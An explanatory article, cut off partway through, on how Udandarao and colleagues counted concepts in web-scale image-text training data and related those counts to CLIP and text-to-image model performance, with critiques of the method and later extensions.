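# How Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts in web-scale image-text training data

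## Why count concepts in training data

Image-text models learn from pictures and their captions, usually many millions of pairs gathered from the web. Some, such as CLIP, match images with text, while others, such as Stable Diffusion, generate images from written prompts. Developers often report "zero-shot" results for these models, meaning results on tasks for which the model had no specific training. These results may not show that a model can handle concepts that are new to it, because its training data may have included examples of them.

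Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. The paper has eight authors, and Vishaal Udandarao and Ameya Prabhu contributed equally. The team posted it in April 2024 and presented it that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A shorter workshop version by six of the eight, *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2024), covered only CLIP.

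Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues asked how a model's performance on a concept depends on how often that concept occurs in its pretraining data, the large collection of image-text pairs on which the model first trains. A concept here is an object, scene, activity or other class named in an evaluation dataset, such as "tench" or "brushing teeth". They studied 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets and tested 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. Their main claim is that each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency adds roughly the same number of points to performance, so steady improvement takes exponentially more data.

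### What "zero-shot" used to mean

For a long time, researchers who tested a model knew what it had trained on. The training set was small, and the test examples came from data they had held back. In their NeurIPS slides, Udandarao and colleagues describe how labelling became expensive as datasets grew, and how several groups proposed zero-shot learning in 2008 and 2009 to avoid this cost. Researchers would train a model on some classes and test it on others, with no overlap. A model that had never trained on a photograph of a tench, a greenish freshwater fish, might have to identify one using a list of its attributes. Anyone could confirm that the tench was new to the model, because the experimenter had deliberately left it out of the training data.

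When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it tested the model on a different kind of zero-shot learning. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) wrote that the term usually refers to unseen categories of object, and that they would use it more broadly, for unseen datasets. By that definition, CLIP's best-known result is zero-shot. The model classified 76.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that come with it. An earlier attempt at the same kind of test had reached 11.5%. But CLIP's training data could still have included thousands of captioned pictures of an ImageNet class such as the tench.

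It had probably seen some. To build the training set, Radford and colleagues searched public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They finished by adding any entries not already on it from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English concepts. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the names of the test classes were among the search terms. Outsiders cannot find out how many pairs each name brought in, because OpenAI never released the dataset. Most replications use open collections instead, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes.

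Udandarao and colleagues wrote on one of their slides about training data in the 2020s, "We have no idea what's in here anymore!" The broader sense of "zero-shot" is still useful, because a classifier that needs no labelled examples is a practical gain, which the 76.2% measures. The figure misleads only if someone reads it in the older sense, as proof that the model recognises classes it never saw.

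### How CLIP gets from captions to classes

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs (32,768 in OpenAI's training runs). Only N of the N² possible image-caption combinations in the batch are real pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity (how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) of the real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N combinations.

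To classify a picture, the user supplies the names of all the classes in the dataset. The text network embeds each name and the image network embeds the picture. If sₖ is the cosine similarity between the picture and the name of class k, the model gives that class the probability

pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The temperature τ, which the model also learns in training, sets how strongly it favours the best match. The most probable class is the answer.

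None of these steps needs a labelled image of a tench. The model relies instead on training pairs that let it connect the word "tench" with the look of the fish, so it is natural to count those pairs. The text network also receives only the class name, which can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains both construction cranes and cranes that fly, and that "boxer", a dog breed in one pet dataset, could also mean an athlete. Putting the name into a short sentence, "A photo of a" followed by the class, improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%.

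A text-to-image model works in the other direction, generating a picture from a written prompt. It also learns from captioned images, so one can ask whether it draws common things better than rare ones.

### The five datasets

Udandarao and colleagues could only count concepts in data they had access to, which ruled out the training set of OpenAI's own CLIP. The ten CLIP models in their main comparison were instead trained on four public datasets. For the text-to-image models, the researchers counted concepts in a fifth dataset.

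| Dataset | Image-text pairs | Where the captions come from | Models compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | Web alt-text, partly rewritten | 2 CLIP models |
| CC-12M | 12.4 million | Web alt-text, with people's names removed | 2 CLIP models |
| YFCC-15M | about 15 million | Titles and descriptions on Flickr | 3 CLIP models |
| LAION-400M | about 413 million | Web alt-text | 3 CLIP models |
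| LAION-Aesthetics | about 161 million | Web alt-text | 24 text-to-image models |

Alt-text is the text a webpage supplies for an image, to be shown if the image cannot load or read aloud by a screen reader. In *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) built the collection now known as CC-3M by heavily filtering images and their alt-text captions from billions of webpages. Their pipeline filtered images by size, shape and offensive content, and captions by language, grammar and word rarity. It then checked how many of the tags Google's image-recognition service gave each image also appeared in its caption. Finally, it rewrote the remaining captions to make them easier for a model to learn from, for example by replacing "Harrison Ford" with "actor" and digits with a # sign.

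That last step can make word counts miss things that are visible in the pictures, because it removes their names from the captions. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) found in *Conceptual 12M* that "chevrolet" appears once in CC-3M and 12,181 times in CC-12M, its larger successor. CC-12M has only about four times as many pairs, so size alone cannot explain the increase. They attribute the new rare words to both the larger scale and the end of the rewriting. One of the evaluation datasets in the 2024 study consists entirely of car models.

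CC-12M, like CC-3M, comes from alt-text across the web rather than from Flickr. Changpinyo and colleagues counted more than 100,000 web domains in it. They kept CC-3M's check on image tags but loosened its image and text filters, allowing captions of up to 256 words. To protect privacy, they replaced people's names with a placeholder, which changed about a quarter of the captions, but they kept the names of places and products. The looser filters let in more captions that didn't fit their images well. Two annotators rated 100 examples and judged 76.6% of the captions a good fit, compared with 90.3% reported for CC-3M.

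YFCC-15M is the Flickr dataset. It is a subset of the collection that *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Shamma and colleagues, 2015) presented, which holds about 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that people uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. The accompanying text came from the uploader or the camera, so many titles are automatic filenames and some descriptions are exposure settings. Radford and colleagues kept only the photos with a title or description in natural English, which left 15 million. That filter tests whether the text is English, so a title that passes may still have nothing to do with what the photo shows.

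Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built the LAION-400M dataset from images and alt-text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They dropped captions shorter than five characters and images smaller than 5 KB, removed duplicates, and then used OpenAI's CLIP to discard every remaining pair whose image and caption had a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. This is a much more direct test of whether a caption fits its picture, but a CLIP model that doesn't recognise some rare bird may give a low score to a correct caption for it. The filter would then remove good pairs for concepts that were already scarce.

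LAION-Aesthetics is a selection from LAION-5B, a later and larger collection. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, applied much the same method to some 50 billion images and kept nearly 6 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion have English captions, for which the similarity cut-off was 0.28. LAION then trained a small model to predict how much people would say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10, and kept the pairs with the highest predicted scores (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). The selection therefore favours attractive pictures, regardless of subject.

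It is less clear which selection the 2024 study used. The paper reports 23,104,076 mismatched pairs in LAION-Aesthetics, or 14.34% of the dataset, which implies a total of about 161 million. Its list of storage requirements is consistent with that total, with 16,110 files for LAION-Aesthetics and 41,408 for LAION-400M, or about 10,000 pairs per file in both. None of the subsets that Schuhmann lists is that size, and the nearest have 120 million and 600 million pairs. Anyone who wanted to repeat the count would first have to determine which version to download.

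The paper also matches models to their pretraining data less closely for the text-to-image models than for CLIP. It treats LAION-Aesthetics as the pretraining data of all 24 text-to-image models, but these include minDALL-E, whose repository has "Conceptual Captions" in its title.

### Earlier counts, and why images

Researchers who study language models had started counting terms in training data about two years before Udandarao and colleagues. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-style models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They gave the models arithmetic problems and unit conversions and looked up how often the terms in each problem occurred in the Pile. The models did better on problems with common terms, and in some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent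 tenth of terms than on the least frequent tenth. This is evidence against the idea that the models had simply learned to multiply, since the method of multiplying is the same for rare numbers as for common ones.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied factual questions. Counting single words was not enough, because a fact connects two things. The researchers used entity linking, which identifies the people, places and other things a text mentions, to count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where someone was born, these are documents that mention both the person and the town. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many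 orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents in the data. Models depended less on the number of relevant documents when they could look documents up. The problem has lasted through several generations of models, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, still describe persistent failures on rare knowledge.

The most similar study of image-text models, *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* by Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), dates from the same months as Udandarao's. Parashar, Lin and colleagues counted concepts in the captions of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, and related the counts to the accuracy of CLIP models. They used the same counts for every model, including models trained on other datasets. Udandarao and colleagues think this approach roughly works, because a concept that is rare in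 one web dataset tends to be rare in the others.

A caption doesn't always name what its image shows. A photo of a dog captioned "Sunday at last" adds nothing to a caption count for dogs. A photo of a cake captioned "golden retriever rescue fundraiser" adds one, but teaches the model little about retrievers. Udandarao and colleagues therefore searched the captions and tagged the images separately, and for their main results counted only the pairs in which they found the concept in both. They reasoned that this count would be closer to the number of examples from which a model can learn to connect a concept's name with its appearance. Caption counts alone also predict performance, so the main finding does not depend on the image tags. But the researchers needed the tags to find pairs whose image and caption have no detected concept in common.

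## Counting a concept in captions and images

Before they could search the captions and tag the images, Udandarao and colleagues needed a list of concepts to look for.

### The list of concepts

The researchers took their list of concepts from the 27 evaluation datasets whose results they wanted to explain. Seventeen of these datasets test classification, and every class name in them became a concept. ImageNet alone supplied 1,000 concepts. Other datasets added birds, cars, aircraft, food, textures, human actions and types of land seen from a satellite.

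The remaining ten datasets have no classes. Two test retrieval, in which a model must find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption, and eight contain prompts for text-to-image models. For these ten, the researchers used the nouns in the captions and prompts as concepts, so "A man is wearing a hat" yields "man" and "hat". They dropped nouns that occurred in fewer than five test samples, to remove ambiguous or irrelevant ones. The final list had 4,029 concepts.

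This list suits the question because every concept on it comes with test results, but it is a poor sample of what the training data contains. It includes nearly 200 car models but leaves out any everyday object that does not appear in any of the tests.

### Searching the captions

Udandarao and colleagues searched 413 million captions for 4,029 concepts. To avoid rereading the captions for each concept, they read each caption once and built an inverted index, which lists, for each word, the captions that contain it. They used spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to label every word with its part of speech, and kept only the common and proper nouns. They then lemmatised these nouns, reducing each to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" and "dog" share one entry.

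A one-word concept needs a single lookup. For a longer name, the search takes the list for each word and keeps the captions that are on all of them. If L(w) is the set of pairs whose caption contains the word w, then for a concept c made up of the words w₁ to wₙ, the text set is

T(c) = L(w₁) ∩ L(w₂) ∩ … ∩ L(wₙ)

and the number of pairs in it is the text frequency. The search ignores the order of the words and the distance between them, which makes it fast but lets in some captions that have nothing to do with the concept.

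### Tagging the images

Images contain no words to index, so the researchers had to decide in advance what to look for. They gave the whole concept list to RAM++, an image-tagging model that scores each concept separately for each image. It turns its raw score z for a concept into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probabilities for one image don't have to add up to 1, unlike when CLIP picks a class, so an image can receive many tags or none. Udandarao and colleagues counted a concept as present when its probability reached 0.7, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.85. The images that pass form the set I(c), and the number of images in this set is the concept's image frequency.

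They also gave the tagger a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, in addition to its name. The one for "tench" includes a greenish or brownish body, reddish fins and a pair of barbels near the mouth. Some descriptions are much less useful. The one for the 1993 Volvo 240 Sedan lists the engine size and transmission type, which a photograph of the car won't show. The one for a version of the Boeing 707 describes a narrow-body airliner with four jet engines, which also fits other airliners.

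### Putting the two together

The matched frequency is the number of pairs in both sets:

f(c) = |T(c) ∩ I(c)|

Take "letter opener", which Udandarao and colleagues list among the rarest concepts in LAION-400M. The ten pairs below, and their scores, are invented.

| | Caption | What the image shows | Found in caption | RAM++ score | Tagged at 0.7 | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Antique brass letter opener | A letter opener | Yes | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
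| 2 | Two silver letter openers in a case | Two letter openers | Yes | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Letter opener with a wooden handle | A letter opener half covered by papers | Yes | 0.66 | No | No |
| 4 | Bottle opener and a letter from the brewery | A bottle opener and an envelope | Yes | 0.63 | No | No |
| 5 | Letter opener, sold out | A grey placeholder | Yes | 0.02 | No | No |
| 6 | Victorian paper knife | A letter opener | No | 0.81 | Yes | No |
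| 7 | Gift ideas for the home office | A letter opener and a pen | No | 0.77 | Yes | No |
| 8 | Officer's dagger, 1890 | A dagger | No | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| 9 | Love letter from 1943 | A handwritten page | No | 0.11 | No | No |
| 10 | Dog on a beach | A dog | No | 0.01 | No | No |

The text frequency is 5, the image frequency is 5 and the matched frequency is 2. Pair 4 is a false hit in the caption search, because "letter" and "opener" both occur in the caption but refer to different things. The matched count excludes it because the tagger did not tag the image as a letter opener. The count also excludes pair 8, where the tagger mistook a dagger for a letter opener but the caption search found no match.

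Three pairs actually have both the name in the caption and the object in the picture, so the matched count is one too low. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would correctly add pair 3 but also wrongly add pair 4, bringing the count to 4. Pair 6 isn't counted at any threshold because its caption uses another name for the object.

### Why RAM++, and why 0.7

Udandarao and colleagues also tried object detectors, which draw a box around each object they detect, and models such as CLIP that score how well an image fits a text. They chose RAM++ because few of the images show the complex scenes that suit a detector, and many of the concepts are fine-grained, such as particular bird species. They found that both CLIP and a strong detector called OWL-v2 did poorly on fine-grained concepts.

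Using CLIP to count concepts could also exaggerate the link between frequency and performance. If CLIP is bad at recognising some rare bird, it will miss that bird in the training data as well as in the test, so the bird will seem even rarer than it is. Using a different model, RAM++, reduces this problem but may not remove it, since RAM++ could fail to recognise the same birds.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 because they valued precision, the share of tags that are correct, over recall, the share of true examples that get a tag. They compared thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and saw that the lower two let in images that fitted the concept badly.

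Their evidence for both choices is fairly thin. For the tagger, they show example images on which RAM++ does better than its rivals. For the threshold, they show examples from CC-3M and plots in which frequency and performance correlate at all three settings. Because the correlation holds at all three, the main finding evidently doesn't depend on the threshold, but the plots also can't be used to identify which threshold counts best. The researchers did not measure the tagger's precision or recall.

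Precision would have been easy to check by looking through a hundred tagged images for each of a few dozen concepts. Recall is harder to check because if a letter opener appears in one image in a million, someone would have to look at millions of untagged images to find a handful of misses.

The tagger's errors matter more if it misses some concepts more often than others. If it misses half the examples of every concept, every count halves. Each point on a logarithmic frequency axis then moves left by the same distance (log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3), and the slope of the trend doesn't change. But if it misses a tenth of the dogs and nine tenths of the wormsnakes, wormsnakes will look nine times rarer, relative to dogs, than they are.

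### Where the counts go wrong

Some errors come from words with several meanings. Udandarao and colleagues noticed many such words, including "watch", "bear", "fly", "park" and "wave", among the concepts that occur more than 10,000 times in CC-3M and CC-12M. Keeping only nouns helps with some of these, because "watch" as a verb should never reach the index, but it doesn't help when both meanings are nouns. For example, a caption about cloud storage counts towards "cloud", and only the image tag can then rule the pair out.

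For broad concepts, the text count can instead miss examples. The list includes both "dog" and breeds such as the golden retriever. A caption with "golden retriever" but not "dog" adds nothing to the text frequency of "dog", even though the picture shows a dog.

A more serious problem is that many class names come from specialists, and caption writers use other words. One aircraft class appears as "707320" in the list of descriptions the researchers gave to RAM++. Someone captioning a photo of that plane would more likely write "Boeing 707-320" or "Boeing 707". Even a caption that contained "707320" might not be counted, because a language parser will often label it as a numeral, not a noun. The same goes for the "1993" and "240" in the name of the Volvo. Udandarao and colleagues don't explain how their search treats a word that has no entry in the index.

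The parallel study of LAION captions, *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, avoided some of this by using language models to help count captions that contain any synonym of a concept. Its examples suggest that searching for exact names can miss many captions. The most frequent synonym for the aircraft class "BAE 146-200" was "avro rj85", and for the bird "bank swallow" it was "sand martin". Neither synonym shares a word with its class name, so an index lookup would not connect them.

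The same researchers also measured how much synonyms helped, though for a different purpose. They trained classifiers on images retrieved from LAION-400M by caption, up to 500 per class. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* reports in its supplement that searching for synonyms as well as class names raised accuracy on a dataset of car models from 71.1% to 84.4%. Synonyms did not improve accuracy on food, where the class names are everyday words. Searching only for exact names therefore undercounts some concepts more than others, which can distort a trend. Udandarao and colleagues allowed for synonyms in the descriptions they gave to the image tagger, but they describe nothing similar for the captions, and a pair has to pass both searches.

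An index made only of nouns should miss most adjectives. One of the 17 classification datasets consists of textures, with classes such as "bumpy". The index should have no entry for "bumpy" except where the parser mislabelled it, so the text and matched frequencies should be close to zero however many bumpy things the training data contains. Actions may be undercounted for the same reason. "Blowing candles" is a class in another dataset, and in "a girl blowing out candles" the word "blowing" is a verb.

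Hyphens probably also caused undercounting. Udandarao and colleagues name three concepts with a count of zero, all hyphenated: the red-necked grebe, the SR-20 aircraft and the globe-flower. "Red-necked" is also an adjective, and people often write the other two as "SR20" and "globeflower". The red-necked grebe is a water bird that lives across much of the northern hemisphere, so it is hard to believe that hundreds of millions of web images include no captioned picture of one. The researchers accept that their estimates are noisy and miss many examples, so they left zero-count concepts out of their main plots, though CLIP models often classify these concepts correctly.

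Wu and Ma (2026), in *Mapping the Concept Landscape*, later built an index that can include "bumpy". They also parse captions with spaCy, but they keep verbs as "events" and adjectives and adverbs as "attributes", alongside nouns as "entities". They use the counts to decide which image-text pairs to drop from a training set. They concede that the parser makes mistakes on individual captions but argue that these even out across a whole dataset. That argument is reasonable for random mistakes, but it doesn't apply to a rule that misses the same concept every time, as a noun-only index does with textures.

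### What it cost

Counting concepts at this scale takes a lot of computing. Udandarao and colleagues give the figures below for a single machine, with a GPU for tagging the images and a 48-core processor for the captions.

| Dataset | Storage | Tagging images | Indexing captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 243 GB | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| CC-12M | 1.2 TB | 55 hours | 216 hours |
| YFCC-15M | 1.1 TB | 75 hours | 270 hours |
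| LAION-Aesthetics | 5.4 TB | 805 hours | 2,700 hours |
| LAION-400M | 9.4 TB | 2,070 hours | 7,200 hours |

LAION-400M would take 86 days to tag and 300 days to index. In practice one would split the work across many machines, which is easy because each image-text pair can be processed separately. Tagging took about three minutes per file of some 10,000 images in all five datasets, so the time for another dataset is easy to estimate.

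Indexing the captions took more than three times as long as tagging the images, but the index is more useful for later work. It covers every noun, so adding a concept takes only a lookup. The image tags cover only the 4,029 concepts on the list, so adding one would mean going through the images again. Udandarao and colleagues released more than 300 GB of material, including their counts and descriptions, so anyone who needs only the original list can skip most of this work.

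### How the group changed the method

Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) needed a larger list of concepts for *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*. They wanted to control which concepts appear in each batch of training data, which required knowing what was in every image. They call the original list of 4,029 concepts "rather limited", because it came from evaluation datasets. To build their new dataset, DataConcept, they searched 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp, a public web collection, for 19,261 concepts.

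The extra concepts came from RAM++'s own labels and two object-detection datasets, V3Det and OpenImages. To remove duplicates, the researchers lemmatised the names, tidied the spacing and capitals, and merged near-identical concepts such as "tv" and "television". They found these with WordNet and a phrase-embedding model, and merged two names only if their cosine similarity was above 0.95; "hedgehog" and "porcupine" stayed separate. They also removed concepts they considered unsafe, such as racial descriptions of people. One passage of the supplement to *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* gives the final size of the list as 18,884, but other passages and the main paper give 19,261.

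With the longer list, the old threshold of 0.7 produced too many tags. RAM++'s developers had trained it on 4,585 fairly common concepts, and the new list was about four times as long and included many things that look alike. At 0.7, one picture of a snake received more than 50 tags, among them "boa constrictor", "black mamba", "puff adder" and "barosaur", a dinosaur. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cut this to about 30, and raising it to 0.8 left nearly 20, including several kinds of python. The researchers chose 0.75 because 0.8 left too many images with no tags.

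The same problem could affect the 2024 counts, because the original list also had clusters of lookalikes, including 200 species in just one of its bird datasets. A threshold that works for one list may not work for another. If the tagger tagged a photo of one finch species as several others, the image frequencies of those others would be too high. The captions would correct most of this error in the matched counts, since few captions name the wrong finch.

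Ghosh and colleagues took DataConcept's concepts from the images alone and did not require the caption to agree, so they needed a different way to filter out wrong tags. They used GroundingDINO, a detector that draws boxes around the things named in a text prompt. Prompting it with the whole concept list was slow and made it detect things that weren't there, so they gave it only the tags for each image. They kept a concept if the detector located it with a score above 0.27, a cut-off they chose by inspecting examples.

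They ran the detector on each image at four sizes and merged overlapping boxes for the same concept. Each merged coordinate is an average weighted by the detector's confidence:

x̂ = Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

where xᵢ is the coordinate found at size i and sᵢ is the score there. Boxes found at only one or two sizes lost some of their score. For this step there is a proper measurement. On ten labelled detection tasks, the mean average precision (a standard score that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes) was 0.49 for the merged boxes and 0.42 for the best single size. The researchers picked those ten because results on them varied with image size, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The test also says little about rare snakes, as the tasks involved things like chess pieces, parked cars and mushrooms.

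Of the 19,261 concepts, 12,253 remained. Some of the other 7,000 may be absent from the 128 million images, but according to the supplement, the stricter procedure also removed very rare concepts. The counts are very uneven, with nearly 21 million boxes for "man" and fewer than 500 each for half of the concepts. They can't be compared directly with the 2024 image frequencies, because a picture of five men can add five to the count for "man", whereas RAM++ tags the picture once.

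An exact caption search would have found few of the concepts pictured in DataComp's pool. The researchers took a random million pairs, translated the captions into English and searched them for the names of the concepts detected in each image. The captions contained the exact word only 3.89% of the time. Allowing synonyms, other word forms and similar spellings raised this to between 10% and 33%, depending on how close a match they required. DataComp's pool is unfiltered, so captions in LAION-400M probably name the concepts in their images more often.

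## Checking that the counts predict performance

Udandarao and colleagues then compared the counts with how well each model did on each concept. They measured classification by accuracy and retrieval by the share of searches with the right match in the top ten results.

### How the plots are made

The horizontal axis of each plot shows matched frequency on a logarithmic scale, so 10 to 100 spans the same distance as 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers grouped concepts of similar frequency into bins and plotted the average performance in each bin. They dropped bins that held very few concepts, using a standard outlier rule based on the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values). They also left out every concept with a count of zero.

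For each line they calculated a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. A two-tailed t-test then gives the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the two things were unrelated. For n points with correlation r, the test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With only five points, r has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

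Averaging makes the relation look tidier than it is. Some concepts in a bin may score 10% and others 90%, but the plot shows only their average. If the researchers calculated the correlations from the bin averages, as their wording suggests, scores for individual concepts could vary widely even when the correlation is close to 1.

### The log-linear trend

In all 16 of the main plots, performance rises roughly in a straight line. For classification, that means

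accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

where f is the concept's frequency, a is the accuracy the line gives for a concept that occurs once, and b is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase in frequency. An appendix lists average accuracy by frequency for all ten CLIP models. Five of them are below, with accuracy in per cent. ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14 are a medium and a large version of the same kind of image network.

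| Concept's count | CC-3M, ViT-B-16 | CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.27 | 16.48 | 20.75 | 51.77 | 60.44 |
| 1–10 | 11.98 | 25.59 | 25.06 | 52.09 | 58.87 |
| 10–100 | 17.21 | 32.07 | 29.68 | 57.12 | 62.43 |
| 100–1,000 | 27.48 | 45.65 | 38.73 | 61.32 | 67.63 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.24 | 57.06 | 45.96 | 70.73 | 76.65 |

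Take the CC-12M model. Place each non-zero bin at the middle of its range on the log scale (0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5), and the best-fitting line is

accuracy ≈ 18.5 + 10.8 · log₁₀ f

The formula predicts accuracy of about 40% for a concept with 100 matched pairs, 60% with about 7,000, and 80% with about 500,000. Each additional 20 percentage points requires about 70 times as much data, hence the word "exponential" in the paper's title. The 80% figure extrapolates well beyond the table, and the formula must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

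The actual gains are less regular than in the formula. For the CC-12M model, the three tenfold steps add 6.5, 13.6 and 11.4 points. For the large LAION-400M model, they add 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0, so the gains grow with each step. Accuracy rises at every step for all ten models.

For nine of the ten models, average performance rises least between the 1–10 bin and the 10–100 bin. Counting errors may partly explain this. If the search finds only 5 examples of a concept that really has 500, that concept lands in the lowest bin and raises the bin's average.

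The table also shows that a concept's count is not enough to predict accuracy without knowing the dataset and model. For concepts that occur 10 to 100 times, accuracy is 32.07% with the CC-12M model and 57.12% with the LAION-400M model of the same design. The two bins contain different concepts, but those in the LAION-400M bin should if anything be harder, since they are so rare in a much larger dataset. A model trained on more data may do better on a rare bird because it has learned from many other birds, or the search may have missed more examples in LAION-400M.

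Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend with three wordings of the class prompts and with six retrieval measures. They also found it with SLIP and CyCLIP, two modified versions of CLIP training meant to improve generalisation.

For text-to-image models, automatic scores for how attractive an image is and how well it fits its prompt also rose with concept frequency, though less clearly. Human ratings from an existing benchmark were inconsistent, so the researchers ran their own small study. Six people judged Stable Diffusion's pictures of 360 public figures, and their judgments showed the trend.

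### Concepts with a count of zero

The training data may contain no examples of the concepts that the main plots leave out, so these concepts matter most for "zero-shot" in its older sense.

Udandarao and colleagues checked that leaving out concepts with a count of zero did not create the trend. When they added these concepts to the leftmost bin, where they made up about 60–70% of the concepts, performance still rose with concept count. They also point out that every model is much less accurate on zero-count concepts than on common ones.

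The gap in accuracy between zero-count concepts and those counted 1 to 10 times, however, depends on the training dataset. The model trained on CC-3M scores 4.27% on zero-count concepts and 11.98% on those counted 1 to 10 times. The model trained on the larger LAION-400M scores 60.44% and 58.87%, so it does slightly better on concepts that the search never found. Random guessing would score about 1% or less on most of the test datasets.

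The search may have missed examples of the concepts that have a count of zero but a high score. This is very plausible, because the method has trouble with hyphens, adjectives and specialist names. Or the model may recognise some of these concepts without having trained on them, perhaps by combining what it learned about "grebe" with what it learned about "red" and "neck". The table doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to search LAION-400M for each zero-count concept under its other names and by image, and then test the model on the concepts that were still missing.

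### Dips at high frequency

For the models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy drops slightly among the most common concepts, those that occur more than 10,000 times. Udandarao and colleagues suggest this is because some of these concepts have ambiguous names, such as "watch", and others are broad, such as "dog". Pictures of dogs vary far more than pictures of Boston terriers, so accuracy on "dog" depends heavily on which pictures the test includes.

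The confidence intervals are much wider at high frequencies than at moderate ones, which fits this account. But having few concepts in a bin would also widen the interval, and the researchers' list of very common concepts includes "cucumber", "hammer" and "lipstick", which are neither very broad nor very ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous words and redrawing the lines would be a simple test of the account.

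### Removing images similar to the test

The more pictures of tench a dataset contains, the more likely it is that a few of them closely resemble the tench photos in the test. Frequency might therefore predict accuracy only because common concepts are more likely to have near-copies of the test images in the training data, not because models learn those concepts better.

Similarity between training and test images was a reasonable concern. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how similar each test image was to the closest image in LAION-400M, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate.

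Udandarao and colleagues borrowed the "near-pruning" method from that study. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and very similar images. Near-pruning gives each training image x a score

s(x) = max over test images t of cos(t, x)

and removes the images with the highest scores. The researchers removed 50 million, trained a CLIP model on the remaining 150 million pairs, and counted the concepts again in the smaller dataset. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of frequency.

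How much this rules out depends on which test images Udandarao and colleagues used. The main text describes the removed images as most similar to "the test sets", which suggests every test set, but the appendix mentions only ImageNet's validation set. The original study supports the narrower reading, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned against one test set at a time, either ImageNet's validation set or ImageNet-Sketch.

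That difference matters because pruning against ImageNet affects tests differently. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on datasets similar to ImageNet but raised it in several cases on pictures of handwritten digits and house numbers. Near-copies of Udandarao's satellite and texture test images may therefore have stayed in the training data. The control is more convincing for everyday photographs, since the 50 million pruned images are a quarter of the dataset and must include many that resemble photos in other tests too.

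Other results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues also make near-copies an unlikely explanation for the whole trend. Only 70 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M. The researchers also removed about 8.3 million training images, every one that was closer to an ImageNet-Sketch drawing than anything in ImageNet's own training set. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.21% to 44.78%, still well above the 14% or so they would have expected from a model trained only on ImageNet with similar accuracy on ordinary photos.

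### Training on synthetic images

All the datasets so far come from the web, and concepts that are common in one tend to be common in the others. Something else about common concepts on the web, such as clearer photos or simpler names, could therefore produce the trend in every dataset. To check, Udandarao and colleagues used SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million artificial image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

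To make the dataset, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (*SynthCLIP*, 2024) had a language model, Mistral-7B, write captions of up to 15 words about over 500,000 concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia. Common concepts still appeared more often than rare ones, because a caption about a bird, for example, often mentions a tree as well. The researchers therefore counted the concepts in the captions and selected a subset of captions that favoured rare concepts. They then used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate an image for each caption.

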